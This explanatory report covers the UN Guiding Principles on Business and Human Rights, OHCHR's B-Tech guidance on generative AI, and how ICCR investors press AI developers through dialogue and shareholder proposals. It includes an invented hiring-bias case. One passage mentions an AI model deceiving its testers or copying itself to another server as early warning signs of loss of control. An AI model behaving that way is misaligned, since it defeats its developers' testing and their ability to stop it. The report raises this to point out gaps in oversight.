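# The UN Guiding Principles and the UN's B-Tech Project in ICCR's engagement with AI companies

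## What are the UN Guiding Principles, the B-Tech Project and ICCR?

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) are 31 principles on what governments and companies should do about the harm that business does to people. The UN Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, endorsed them in June 2011. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) launched the B-Tech Project in 2019 to interpret the UNGPs for the technology industry. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a US coalition of faith-based and other investors, cites the UNGPs when its members press companies whose shares they own, which now include developers of artificial intelligence. ICCR coordinates investors' human rights work through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, which it created in 2018.

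### The Guiding Principles

Human rights treaties bind states and generally place no direct legal obligations on companies, so what companies owe to people was long disputed. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked for a special representative to clarify this, and John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, was appointed. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) describes how Ruggie held 47 consultations and expert meetings over six years, presented a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy" in 2008, and then wrote the UNGPs to put it into practice. The Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, according to a 2022 United Nations report on the technology sector.

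In the official text, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the principles stand under three headings, known as the three pillars:

- The state's duty to protect (Principles 1 to 10). States must protect people against abuse by companies, through laws, policies and courts. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps.
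- The corporate responsibility to respect (Principles 11 to 24). Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address the harm in which they are involved.
- Access to remedy (Principles 25 to 31). People whose rights a company has harmed should have an effective way to obtain redress, through courts or through other complaint procedures, including the company's own.

The responsibility to respect covers all internationally recognized human rights. At a minimum, these are the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants of 1966 and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. The responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size or industry, even where national law is weak or absent. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide OHCHR wrote in collaboration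 with Ruggie, explains that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so a company cannot cancel a harm in one place with a benefit in another.

The UNGPs are not a treaty, and their opening section rules out reading them "as creating new international law obligations". OHCHR nevertheless rejects the description "just voluntary", for reasons set out in the United Nations answers of 2014. States' duty to protect rests on treaties that do bind them. National laws already make parts of the corporate responsibility legally binding, and companies can write it into contracts that courts will enforce. Companies also face what OHCHR calls the "court of public opinion", in which it includes investors, employees, communities and consumers. This last argument is weaker than the others, since the public punishes some companies and overlooks others. But it matters most here, because when a shareholder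 cites the UNGPs to a US company, there is usually no US court that would enforce them against it.

### The steps of due diligence

Under Principle 15, a company needs a policy commitment, a human rights due diligence process, and a way to remedy harm. Principles 16 to 22 set out these requirements in more detail.

The policy commitment (Principle 16) comes first. In this public statement, approved at its most senior level, the company sets out what it expects of its staff, its business partners and others directly linked to its products. The commitment should also shape daily operations. The commentary mentions pay incentives, purchasing and lobbying as areas where a company's practice can contradict its policy.

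Due diligence itself (Principle 17) is a continuing process, because the risks change as the business does. It has four steps:

1. Identify and assess (Principle 18). The company works out which harms it causes or might cause, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the people at risk. The aim is to understand "specific impacts on specific people". Assessment should come before a new activity and before major decisions, such as a product launch or a change of policy, and then recur at intervals.
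2. Act (Principle 19). The company gives responsibility for each problem to the right level and department, with a budget and oversight, and takes steps to prevent or reduce the harm.
3. Track (Principle 20). It checks whether those steps worked, using both numbers and qualitative evidence, including feedback from the people affected.
4. Communicate (Principle 21). It tells outsiders how it is dealing with its effects on people. A company whose operations carry risks of severe harm should report formally, with enough information for readers to judge whether its response is adequate. It may protect legitimate commercial secrets.

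Remediation (Principle 22) applies when a company has caused or contributed to harm. Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, restoring what a person lost, or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. One way to seek it is through a grievance mechanism, which lets affected people complain directly to the company. Patterns in these complaints can also help with the first step of due diligence by revealing problems that the company's own assessment missed.

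A human rights impact assessment studies how a company, product or policy affects people's rights, and belongs mainly to the first step. A company that publishes one has shown that it looked for harm. The second and third steps concern whether it then changed anything.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The UNGPs distinguish three kinds of involvement, and OHCHR's 2012 guide illustrates each.

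| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A factory exposes workers to hazardous conditions without adequate safety equipment | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to remedy harm already done |
| It contributes to the harm | An internet company gives a government data about users, and the government uses the data to prosecute dissidents | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help to remedy harm already done |
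| It is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | Medical institutions use scans to screen for female foetuses | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide remedy itself |

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of another party that is causing harm. A company with too little leverage should try to increase it, for instance by offering the other party incentives or training, or by acting with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. Under the UNGPs, having little leverage limits what a company can do but doesn't remove its responsibility, so even a supplier with little influence over a large customer must try to change that customer's harmful conduct.

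In the United Nations guide, a company's value chain includes both the businesses that supply it and those that receive its products or services. Due diligence can therefore cover end use, meaning what customers and users do with a product after its sale or release, even when the company didn't intend that use.

There is no sharp line between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it. OHCHR cautiously described its examples of contribution as cases of companies "being accused of contributing", and the classification can depend heavily on what the company did to make the harm possible. This matters because only a company that caused or contributed to harm has a responsibility to help remedy it. A company criticized over a customer's conduct therefore has a reason to describe itself as only directly linked to the harm.

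### Severity, salient risk and material risk

Few large companies can deal with every problem at once. Under Principle 24, a company that has to choose should begin with the most severe harms and those that would become irreparable if it delayed. Severity has three elements: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (any limits on restoring those people to a position at least as good as before). A harm can be severe because of just one of these elements. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore what people had.

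Ordinary risk management in effect multiplies how bad an event would be by how likely it is. In the UN guide, severity matters most, and likelihood mainly helps a company decide which problems to address first. Even a small company may need comprehensive, formal procedures if the risk to people is high. The UN's 2014 answers give the example of a gold trader with 20 employees that buys from countries in conflict.

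A risk is salient if it ranks high on this scale of harm to people, and material if it matters to investors because it could affect the company's finances. A security flaw that exposes a few dozen dissidents to arrest might cost a company almost nothing and still be its most salient risk, while a rise in chip prices could be highly material without affecting anyone's rights. Under the commentary to Principle 17, a company can handle human rights within its general risk management, provided that the process goes beyond "material risks to the company itself" to include risks to the people affected.

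Salient and material risks can also overlap. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation can make harm to people expensive for a company, and the commentary to Principle 3 recognizes that human rights impacts are sometimes material to a company's economic performance. Investors can therefore ask a company to deal with a harm because the UNGPs expect it to, or because the harm threatens the value of their shares. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2019) distinguished the two kinds of risk when it listed disclosure of salient risks, "as opposed to material risks", among the gaps it wanted technology companies to close.

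### The B-Tech Project

The UNGPs apply to every industry and contain no rules specific to software, data or AI. OHCHR started B-Tech because governments were responding piecemeal to the problems of digital technology, and much of the industry had not engaged with the human rights risks of its work. OHCHR discussed a draft scoping paper at RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, in June 2019 and opened the draft to public comment. It published the final version, *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019), that November.

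The paper has four focus areas, which the Internet Governance Forum (2019) listed when OHCHR presented the project there:

- the harm to people that can follow from the way a technology company makes its money
- how companies should carry out due diligence on the end use of their products
- who answers for harm once it has happened, and how the people affected obtain redress
- a "smart mix of measures", meaning the combination of regulation and other policies that governments might adopt

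B-Tech has since published papers on all three pillars and, later, guidance on generative AI. It also brings companies together in a group called the Community of Practice. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) lists that year's members as Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. Each company nominates two people to attend online meetings on particular parts of due diligence and remedy, with outside experts present as "critical friends". Each also sends an executive to a yearly dialogue with the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The group's publications include short briefing notes and case studies that do not name the company concerned. This anonymity probably makes discussion franker, but it also means investors cannot learn from the case studies how a given member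 performed.

An undated article in UN Today describes other B-Tech work, including public webinars, a working group of companies and civil society organizations, and a tool that helps investors question technology companies about their business models. B-Tech provides guidance, advice and discussion, but has no power to inspect or penalize companies. The project was still active in July 2026 and was preparing a guide to due diligence on individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

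### ICCR and the Investor Alliance

ICCR grew out of a campaign in 1971 over investments in apartheid South Africa. Its members include Catholic religious orders, Protestant pension boards, Jewish and Muslim investors, hospital systems, trade unions and commercial asset managers. In a statement of 26 August 2025, ICCR (2025) said its members included over 300 institutional investors. According to its website in 2026, ICCR members manage more than $4 trillion in assets. The organization itself is small, with revenue of $3.9 million in 2025.

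The Investor Alliance had more than 150 investors in 14 countries, with over $9 trillion in assets, according to ICCR's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (August 2026). Some investors belong to both bodies, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Both asset figures cover everything the investors manage, so they don't show how many shares these investors hold in any AI company or how many votes they can cast at one.

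ICCR names the UNGPs as a key framework for its dealings with companies, alongside the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The Investor Alliance is tied to the UNGPs more closely, since its stated purpose is to help companies and investors meet their responsibilities under them. The UNGPs cover investors because the corporate responsibility to respect human rights applies to all business enterprises, including asset managers. For an asset manager, talking to a company and voting its shares are forms of leverage.

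The work usually starts with dialogue, in which investors write to a company, meet its staff and ask it to change a policy or disclose more. In the year to August 2026, for example, 24 investors in the Alliance approached 10 technology companies about their scores from Ranking Digital Rights, a project that grades such companies on users' rights. Nine of the approaches led to active engagements.

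If talks stall, a shareholder can file a shareholder proposal, a short written request that goes on the ballot at the company's annual meeting. The vote is usually non-binding, so the board can decline to act even if the proposal wins a majority. Proposals put pressure on directors through publicity and by showing them what investors think. Many never reach a vote because the shareholder withdraws them after the company offers some or all of what the shareholder wants. These withdrawals can achieve more than a vote, though outsiders may struggle to learn exactly what the company promised. In the 2026 season, ICCR members asked six companies to disclose their lobbying payments and reached agreements with three.

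A company may also try to keep a proposal off the ballot. Companies used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to confirm that it would not object. In November 2025 the SEC announced that it would suspend this process, which made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on their own judgment. Shareholders can still go to court. When the police-equipment maker Axon moved to exclude a proposal on political spending, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, an ICCR member, sued. Axon settled and agreed to publish its direct political spending every year.

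## What does the UN guidance ask of a company that develops AI?

Under the UN guidance, a company that develops AI should examine how it makes money, how customers use its models, and how much its own decisions contribute to any resulting harm. B-Tech set out most of this in 2020 in a series of "foundational papers" for technology companies in general, and applied it to generative AI in 2023. Other UN reports have since dealt with governments and with organizations that buy AI. B-Tech's papers add no new obligations to the UNGPs.

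### Risks in the business model

The UN B-Tech Project's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, published in July 2020, divides a business model into what a company sells and to whom, how the company produces and delivers it, and how the company earns revenue. Each part can put people at risk. An AI developer might sell to a police force that discriminates, train its models on personal data that people never agreed to share, or earn more advertising revenue the longer users talk to its chatbot.

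B-Tech's point is that such harm can be a normal result of the business rather than an accident. Its comparison is fast fashion, where the promise of new clothes at very low prices leads brands to buy in ways that make it hard for suppliers to guarantee basic labour rights. B-Tech suggested looking at several features that are common across the technology industry:

- reliance on more, and more intimate, data about people
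- quick releases and "testing in the wild", which can outpace a company's due diligence
- dependence on a technology that can lead to abuses, whether people use it as intended or misuse it
- a focus on paying customers that raises the risks for everyone else

An AI developer may have all four. B-Tech noted that a more powerful tool can usually do more harm when misused, and that commercial secrecy discourages a company from looking for the risks or discussing them.

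B-Tech expects boards, founders and executives, as well as the staff who run human rights programmes, to deal with these problems. They should reward product and sales teams for preventing harm, stress-test designs, and look closely at new markets where legal protection or digital literacy is weak. Their lobbying should not undermine laws meant to protect the people the business puts at risk. If a company can't control the risks within its existing business model, it should change the model.

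Changing the model could be very expensive, and B-Tech did not define when a company has to do it. It left the meaning of "reasonable action" to further discussion among companies, investors, civil society and governments. A developer and its critics can therefore both cite the paper when they disagree about whether the developer has done enough. B-Tech also recognized that protecting one right can make another harder to protect. For example, guaranteeing anonymity on a message board makes it harder to identify users who incite violence.

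### Harm by customers and users

The UN B-Tech Project's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covers the first step of due diligence. A company should consider all human rights and every stage at which its decisions could lead to harm, from design and promotion to licensing and use. It should then focus on the most serious, widespread or lasting harms and explain its choice to outsiders. A developer of general-purpose models especially needs to set priorities, because one model may have thousands of uses, too many to study in depth.

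In its 2022 report on the technology sector, the United Nations called for due diligence to start early in product design. One of the report's examples of misuse is an employer that uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff. A developer that doesn't consider such customers until after release has fewer ways to protect people. Although it can still change its terms of use, it can't recall a model that users have already downloaded.

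The UN B-Tech Project explains in *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) that a company can contribute to a harm even when somebody else uses its product to cause it. The 2022 UN report counts design, development, marketing, sale, licensing and deployment among a technology company's "own activities". So a developer can't call itself merely linked to a harm just because a customer made the final decision.

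Ruggie (2017), in a letter about the UNGPs and the OECD's similar guidelines for multinational companies, named three factors for separating contribution from linkage: how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm; how far it could or should have known about it; and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were. Ruggie argued that the decision requires judgment and that simple either-or tests may miss what matters. The table applies the factors to an AI developer, with invented examples.

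| Factor | Suggests contribution | Suggests direct linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling or encouraging | The developer advertises its model to employers as a way to reject applicants automatically | An employer uses a general writing assistant to reject applicants, against the terms of use |
| Knowledge | The developer's own tests showed bias, or it ran no tests for an obvious risk | The employer hid what it was doing, and reasonable checks would not have revealed it |
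| Mitigation | The developer relies on a line in its terms of use | The developer tests its safeguards, monitors for misuse and suspends customers who break the rules |

Choosing not to look for problems doesn't help a developer, because the knowledge factor includes what it should have known. A developer that was only linked to a harm when a customer first misused its model may later contribute to it if the developer learns of the misuse and keeps supplying the customer. The factors have no fixed weights, so two careful assessors could classify the same developer differently.

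### The generative AI papers

In November 2023, after six months of research and consultation, B-Tech published three papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The main paper is about responsible development and deployment, a second contains a taxonomy of harms, and a third describes what companies were already doing. B-Tech summarized the results in *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023).

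B-Tech gives a special role to the developers of advanced foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. It regards thorough due diligence by these developers as an important basis for managing risk along the whole value chain. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, for example, usually can't inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests, so it depends on what the developer found and chose to disclose.

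Other firms in the chain have their own responsibilities. B-Tech includes among them suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, companies involved in a system's life cycle, and users or operators of the finished product. For instance, a data supplier would have to examine how it obtained its data, and an employer how a recruitment tool affects applicants.

In B-Tech's view, states should combine regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements, and keep their policies consistent with one another. Governments had not made due diligence central to their plans for AI. *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* (Roehrl, 2024) quotes B-Tech's complaint that AI initiatives tended to leave out the due diligence expected under the UNGPs and the OECD guidelines.

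The taxonomy sorts harms by the human right affected, regardless of the technical fault that caused them. Harm from a hiring model that disadvantages women would come under equality and non-discrimination. If the same model revealed an applicant's medical history, that harm would come under privacy. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) cites the taxonomy on a less obvious right, freedom of thought, which companies may affect when they use personal data and targeted advertising to influence people's ideas and purchases. Because the categories come from international agreements, a developer can't decide for itself which harms count.

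But this arrangement has no separate category for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. It also has none for catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to design a biological weapon. B-Tech's published highlights mention neither. A developer could still include both on the basis of their effects on people. Mass deaths would violate the right to life, and the risk would rank very high for scale, scope and irremediability.

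This approach may miss early warning signs. A model that deceives its testers or copies itself to another server may not have hurt anyone yet, so a developer that works through a list of rights could overlook it. Consulting the people at risk wouldn't reveal this behaviour either. The developer would need technical tests for dangerous behaviour and a rule for when to stop development, and the UNGPs contain neither.

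### A worked example

This case and its numbers are invented. An employer licenses a developer's model for ranking job applicants, and expects to screen 200,000 people with it in a year and interview 20% of them. About 10,000 of the applicants have gaps in their work history because of illness or disability. In the developer's tests, only 8% of people with such gaps ranked high enough for an interview, although they were as well qualified as everyone else. At that rate, 800 of them would get an interview instead of 2,000, so 1,200 people would unfairly lose the chance of a job.

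The developer also sees a privacy risk because the employer may keep applicants' CVs past its promised deletion date.

| | Unfair rejection | CVs kept too long |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | High: it may cost someone a job | Low, if nobody else sees the CVs |
| Scope | 1,200 people | 200,000 people |
| Irremediability | High once the employer has filled the jobs | Low: the employer can delete the files |
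| Likelihood | 50% | 90% |
| Expected number affected | 600 | 180,000 |
| Priority | First | Second |

Under the UNGPs, unfair rejection comes first because it does graver harm and because delay would make that harm permanent. Multiplying likelihood by the number of people would instead put the risk to the CVs far ahead. The ranking still takes judgment, since scope alone can make a harm severe. If the CVs contained medical records and hackers were likely to steal them, the order might be reversed.

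The employer causes the unfair rejections because it decides whom to interview. On Ruggie's factors, the developer contributes to them. It sold the model for ranking applicants and knew about the problem from its own tests. Its only safeguard is a contract clause requiring a person to review low-ranked applicants, and it has not checked whether such reviews work. If the developer's software has a deletion function that the employer neglects to use, the developer is linked to the storage of CVs but does not contribute to it.

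The developer has a lot of leverage over the employer because it controls the model and can suspend the licence. It should fix the ranking before launch. Suppose it instead relies on the contract clause and tracks the results.

Of the first 50,000 applicants, 2,500 have gaps caused by illness or disability. At the normal rate, 500 of them would get interviews, but only 250 do, because the reviewers have been approving the model's rankings with little thought. The developer puts a senior manager in charge, with a budget, and switches off the ranking until engineers have retrained the model. Among the remaining 150,000 applicants, 7,500 have such gaps and 1,425 of them get interviews, which at 19% is close to the normal rate. The developer keeps tracking the figures, partly because complaints suggest that parents returning to work face a similar problem.

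In its public report, the developer gives the original test results, explains why the human reviews failed, and compares the interview rates before and after the repair. It leaves out the model's technical details as commercial secrets. The employer informs the applicants directly, since people can't challenge a system they don't know about.

The developer should also help to provide a remedy. According to the UN B-Tech Project's *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, technology companies may be able to remedy some harms directly, for instance through their own complaint procedures. Here the developer needs the employer's help, because only the employer can offer interviews. Reviewers reread the applications of the 2,250 people with gaps who were unsuccessful in the first batch, and find 240 who should have had an interview. The employer interviews 180 of them for jobs still open.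 The other 60 had applied for jobs it has since filled, so the developer and the employer share the cost of compensating them.

### UN guidance since 2023

The Working Group's report of May 2025 covers states and businesses that, like the employer, buy and use AI but do not develop it. The Working Group, a panel of experts that reports to the Human Rights Council, drew on more than 75 written submissions and concentrated on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The report is therefore of limited help to the developer of a general-purpose model.

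The report still affects developers, because the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights encourages customers to use their leverage over them. When buying a system, a customer can demand a list of its software components or documents that help explain its results. Customers can also act together if each is too small to influence a developer alone. Where the risk to people is high, the Working Group wants transparency about algorithms to take precedence over trade secrets. This goes further than the UNGPs, which let a company protect legitimate commercial secrets when it reports.

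On hiring, the Working Group calls for workers and unions to take part in discussions about AI, and for oversight that keeps decisions explainable. It reports that IBM asked stakeholders to help test and refine AI hiring tools, and that the staffing company Adecco aims to keep a person involved in hiring and firing decisions. These examples come from a submission and from Adecco's own principles, so they are better evidence of what the companies intend than of how applicants fared. The Working Group also found that many businesses were still at an early stage of identifying harms linked to the AI they buy.

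OHCHR addressed developers in a separate 2025 report on technology companies and AI. Its recommendations include due diligence, effective complaint procedures and open communication about risks, according to *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*, a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. OHCHR also raised the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI systems, whom a developer would miss if it looked only at its customers.

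OHCHR's report of June 2026 is mainly about the duties of states. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, says the report recommends that states require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use. If a system's risks can't be reduced effectively, states should refrain from deploying it or prohibit that use. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Presents a report on human rights and artificial intelligence*, the report also recommends removing excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from obtaining justice. A government that followed this advice would make parts of a developer's due diligence a legal requirement.

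The 2026 report also covers harm that builds up across a group. If 100 employers used the same hiring model, each might wrongly reject only a few disabled applicants and notice nothing unusual. Together they could keep many people out of work, and the developer might be the only company able to see the pattern.

B-Tech's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* is a guide for lawmakers who want to write such rules. It has four stages: defining the problem, finding the gaps in existing law, choosing a mix of legal and voluntary measures, and designing oversight. B-Tech advises lawmakers to distinguish between companies that cause a harm, those that contribute to it and those that are linked to it, and to prioritize the most severe risks.

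B-Tech's guide to due diligence on individual products was still unfinished on 8 July 2026, when Research ICT Africa took part in a panel on the subject in Geneva. The guide would mainly add guidance for the people who design and build a product, whereas most of the earlier guidance is for company leaders. At the panel, the OECD said that companies already have the due diligence framework they need, and that the problem is implementing and enforcing it consistently.

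Pria Chetty, Research ICT Africa's executive director, proposed writing human rights requirements into the technical specifications that product teams already use, so that the requirements apply wherever a company sells the product. For the invented hiring model, a specification might block release if interview rates for equally qualified applicants with and without career gaps differed by more than one percentage point. B-Tech had not said whether the final guide would include such requirements.

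## What do ICCR members ask of AI companies, and how much of it comes from the UN guidance?

ICCR members ask AI companies to study how their products affect people's rights, to make their boards responsible for the risks, and to disclose how they deal with harmful customers. Most of these requests match due diligence steps in the UNGPs. B-Tech's influence is harder to trace. Of the 10 proposals that ICCR labelled as AI proposals in the 2026 season, only one cites the UNGPs, and none mentions B-Tech.

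### The investors' own responsibility

According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024), an investor and the company it invests in each have their own responsibility under the UNGPs, so neither can leave it to the other.

Suppose a pension fund owns shares in a developer whose model helps a government track dissidents. The fund would normally have only a direct link to the harm. But the Working Group warns that in some cases of continuing harm, an investor that fails to use its leverage may become a contributor. The fund would then share responsibility for remedying the harm.

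An investor also needs information for its own due diligence. The Working Group advises investors not to rely only on companies' own reports of consulting affected people, which have proved unreliable in many cases. Commercial ratings are a poor substitute because they tend to cover human rights as a financial risk to investors. An investor therefore has reason to ask for a published impact assessment or an outside review, even when a company has a good rating.

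Many investors have not taken the first step themselves. More than 1,900 signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network, reported having guidelines on human rights, but just under 1,200 reported a commitment to respect human rights as the UNGPs and the OECD guidelines define it.

### The exchange with B-Tech

Members of the Investor Alliance made the technology sector a priority in 2018, the year before B-Tech began, and were already using the UNGPs with companies when OHCHR asked for comments on its plans. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *UN Human Rights B-Tech Project Consultation*, its 2019 response, the Alliance asked B-Tech to treat institutional investors as an audience for its work and to write recommendations for them. It also wanted:

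- help for companies in telling salient risks from material ones
- case studies of failures as well as good practice
- stricter due diligence where companies supply technology to conflict zones
- a strong emphasis on laws that make due diligence mandatory

The Alliance reported that some companies believed they had little or no responsibility for harm their customers caused. It cautioned B-Tech against accepting the excuse that a company is too far removed from its users to influence them. It also urged B-Tech to focus on measuring and improving results for people, rather than on policies and processes.

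In January 2021, B-Tech published a briefing for investors, *Rights-respecting investment in technology companies*. According to a summary by the research library Altiorem, the briefing advises investors to assess whether a company can anticipate harm to people by examining its governance, its policies and its contact with those affected. B-Tech also advised investors to prioritize the most severe effects of their investments.

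A more practical tool followed in March 2023. It contains questions for boards and executives and a framework for judging their answers, as described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN B-Tech project launches Institutional Investor Business Model Tool* (2023). B-Tech designed it mainly for investors in companies that have outgrown the start-up and early growth stages. It divided the questions among "engagement cards", each on one problem, which a second summary, Altiorem's *Human rights risks in tech*, describes:

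| Card | What an investor should find out |
|---|---|
| Governance of the business model | Whether the board and executives regularly review the risks to people in how the company makes money |
| Algorithm-supported decisions | How the company deals with the risks when its success depends on machine learning that makes decisions affecting people's rights |
| High-risk customers or users | What it does about customers over whom it has little leverage, by law or as a matter of standard practice |
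| Conflict-affected and high-risk areas | Whether it has procedures to reduce and manage risks there |
| Low-leverage sales practices | Whether it sells in ways that leave it little influence over the buyer, and how it limits the resulting harm |

An investor could use the second card with the developer of a hiring model, and the third with a company that sells data analysis to intelligence agencies.

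The tool met two of the Alliance's 2019 requests by addressing investors and covering conflict zones. B-Tech said investors, companies and civil society helped develop the questions, but its announcement named none of them. The Alliance may have influenced the tool, but the timing and the overlap don't prove it. B-Tech has since worked with the Project Liberty Institute on further guidance for technology investors.

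### What investors ask of the whole industry

The Alliance had set out its own demands two years before the tool appeared. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement on Corporate Accountability for Digital Rights* (2021), investors urged technology companies to do four things:

1. Publish a human rights policy, make the board and managers accountable for it, and carry out due diligence that includes consulting affected people.
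2. Disclose enough for outsiders to understand how the company restricts or shapes speech, and how it assesses, reduces and remedies risks to users.
3. Give users control over whether the company collects data about them and how it uses those data, with access to remedy when they need it.
4. Account for harm from algorithms and targeted advertising, including by disclosing where the company uses algorithms and what rules govern them.

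The first demand comes almost directly from the UNGPs. Much of the detail in the other demands comes from Ranking Digital Rights, whose recommendations the investors explicitly endorsed. The UNGPs contain no rule about publishing policies on algorithms or opting out of data collection.

More than 170 institutions with over $9 trillion in assets endorsed these expectations, but far fewer engage with companies directly. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Actions on Digital Rights and AI Accountability* puts the number at over 25, with 20 technology companies on their list.

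The Investor Alliance for Human Rights later adapted the demands to AI. Its *Investor Statement and Asks on Digital Rights and AI Accountability* changed the fourth demand to "account for harms from artificial intelligence" but called for nearly the same disclosures. The endorsements still referred to the 2021 statement, which investors signed before the generative AI boom. The endorsements show broad support for openness about algorithms, but the investors did not endorse any specific test or safeguard for a large language model.

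An Alliance briefing on AI is closer to a full programme of due diligence. As Altiorem's *Salient Issue Briefing* summarizes it, a company should adopt a policy that senior leaders endorse, repeatedly assess the effects of its AI, and use the findings in its work. It should also keep people in charge of AI systems, audit the systems after release, and remedy harms or cooperate in remedying them. Investors can also ask whether a company's lobbying contradicts its human rights commitments, as it would if a developer publicly supported fair AI but opposed a law against biased hiring software.

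Investors have asked governments to make some of this compulsory. In February 2023, 149 investors with $1.66 trillion in assets made recommendations on the EU's proposed AI Act. The draft circulated for signature, *Investor Statement Sign-on*, called for companies that provide or use AI systems to assess their impacts at every stage from design to end use. Under its proposals, companies would have had to publish the assessments of high-risk systems in an EU database, and people harmed by AI would have gained a right to an effective remedy and a way to complain to national authorities.

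The draft also called for bans on several uses of AI, including predictive policing, emotion recognition and facial recognition in public places. Here the investors went beyond the UNGPs, which do not list forbidden products. Publishing each assessment is also more than Principle 21 requires.

In July 2023 the Alliance made similar requests to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy. It asked for mandatory due diligence, restrictions on AI in high-risk situations, and safeguards for its use in policing and national security.

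*Call for Inputs*, which ICCR and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights submitted to the UN Working Group in January 2025, covers companies that buy AI. The two groups raised concerns about pay systems that give people different hourly rates for similar work, and about the use of AI to deny health insurance claims. They also argued that data centres could increase carbon emissions and household electricity bills. They found that health companies' human rights policies often don't mention AI, even at companies that carry out impact assessments, and recommended that companies connect the two.

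### What the shareholder proposals request

Members who file a shareholder proposal have to narrow such broad demands to one request to one company. By 20 February 2026, ICCR members had filed 415 proposals for the season, including 255 on corporate governance and 34 on human and worker rights, according to ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026). The table compares five of the proposals with the UN steps.

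| Company | Request | Closest step of due diligence | Ground the filers give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Publish the results of a human rights impact assessment of how customers use its products | Identify and assess; communicate | The UNGPs, Palantir's human rights policy, and material risk |
| Palantir | Commission an outside report on how it checks whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to abuses in conflict zones | All four steps, and remedy | Palantir's policy, the UNGPs, the OECD guidelines, international law, and material risk |
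| Alphabet | Give the board's audit committee formal oversight of AI, including risks to human rights | Act, by assigning responsibility and oversight | Financial and legal risk, and the practice of other companies |
| Salesforce | Report whether its AI complies with its human rights commitments and its principles for ethical AI | Track; communicate | Its own commitments, and legal, operational and reputational risk |
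| Amazon | Report whether its AI sales match its Responsible AI Approach | Track; communicate | Its own policy, and material risk |

Palantir sells data analysis software to governments and companies. The filers of the first proposal point out that Palantir says its human rights policy is aligned with the UNGPs, but doesn't disclose whether it carries out impact assessments. They say immigration officers use its AI to combine social media activity with private data and find people to deport. These allegations are about what customers do, so the request depends on Palantir's responsibility for how customers use its products.

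The second Palantir proposal is about war. The filers cite Palantir's part in Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to identify enemy targets, and its work for Israeli security forces. They ask how Palantir assesses, reduces, reports and remedies the risks. This request is very close to the sequence in the UNGPs, but it isn't specific to AI. GE Aerospace, which makes jet engines, received the same request in almost identical words.

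Investors who filed a shareholder proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company, want the charter of the board's audit committee to cover AI risks that may affect the human rights of users and others. This would restore and extend oversight that the board had removed. Alphabet formally gave board committees oversight of civil and human rights in 2020 but, according to the filers, deleted it from the charters of its audit committee and its risk and compliance committee in October 2025. The filers argue that this left a gap just as Alphabet was investing more than $75 billion a year, mainly in AI. They name Microsoft and Cisco among the companies that have already assigned AI to a board committee.

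An earlier proposal to Alphabet was closer to the first step of due diligence. *The Practical Application of the UN Guiding Principles* (2022), a submission to OHCHR by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, reported that the Alliance's members had asked Alphabet and Facebook for human rights impact assessments of their targeted advertising. The companies make money from this advertising, and algorithms use data about each person to choose who sees it. Under a charter amendment, Alphabet's directors would have to watch for problems, but nobody would have to study the advertising business and publish the findings.

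The Salesforce filers complain that the company relies on an internal ethics office and staff workshops but publishes no audits or impact assessments. They compare Salesforce unfavourably with Microsoft and Google, which publish yearly transparency reports.

The Amazon filers focus on customers. They cite the company's cloud contract with Israel, its hosting of US immigration databases, and its plans for facial recognition in Ring doorbell cameras. They also cite an investigation that found the Israeli contract bars Amazon from suspending the service, even if Israel breaks Amazon's terms. If so, Amazon gave up some of its strongest leverage when it signed. Under the UNGPs this would be a serious failing, but the filers describe it as a conflict with Amazon's policy and a source of legal and reputational risk.

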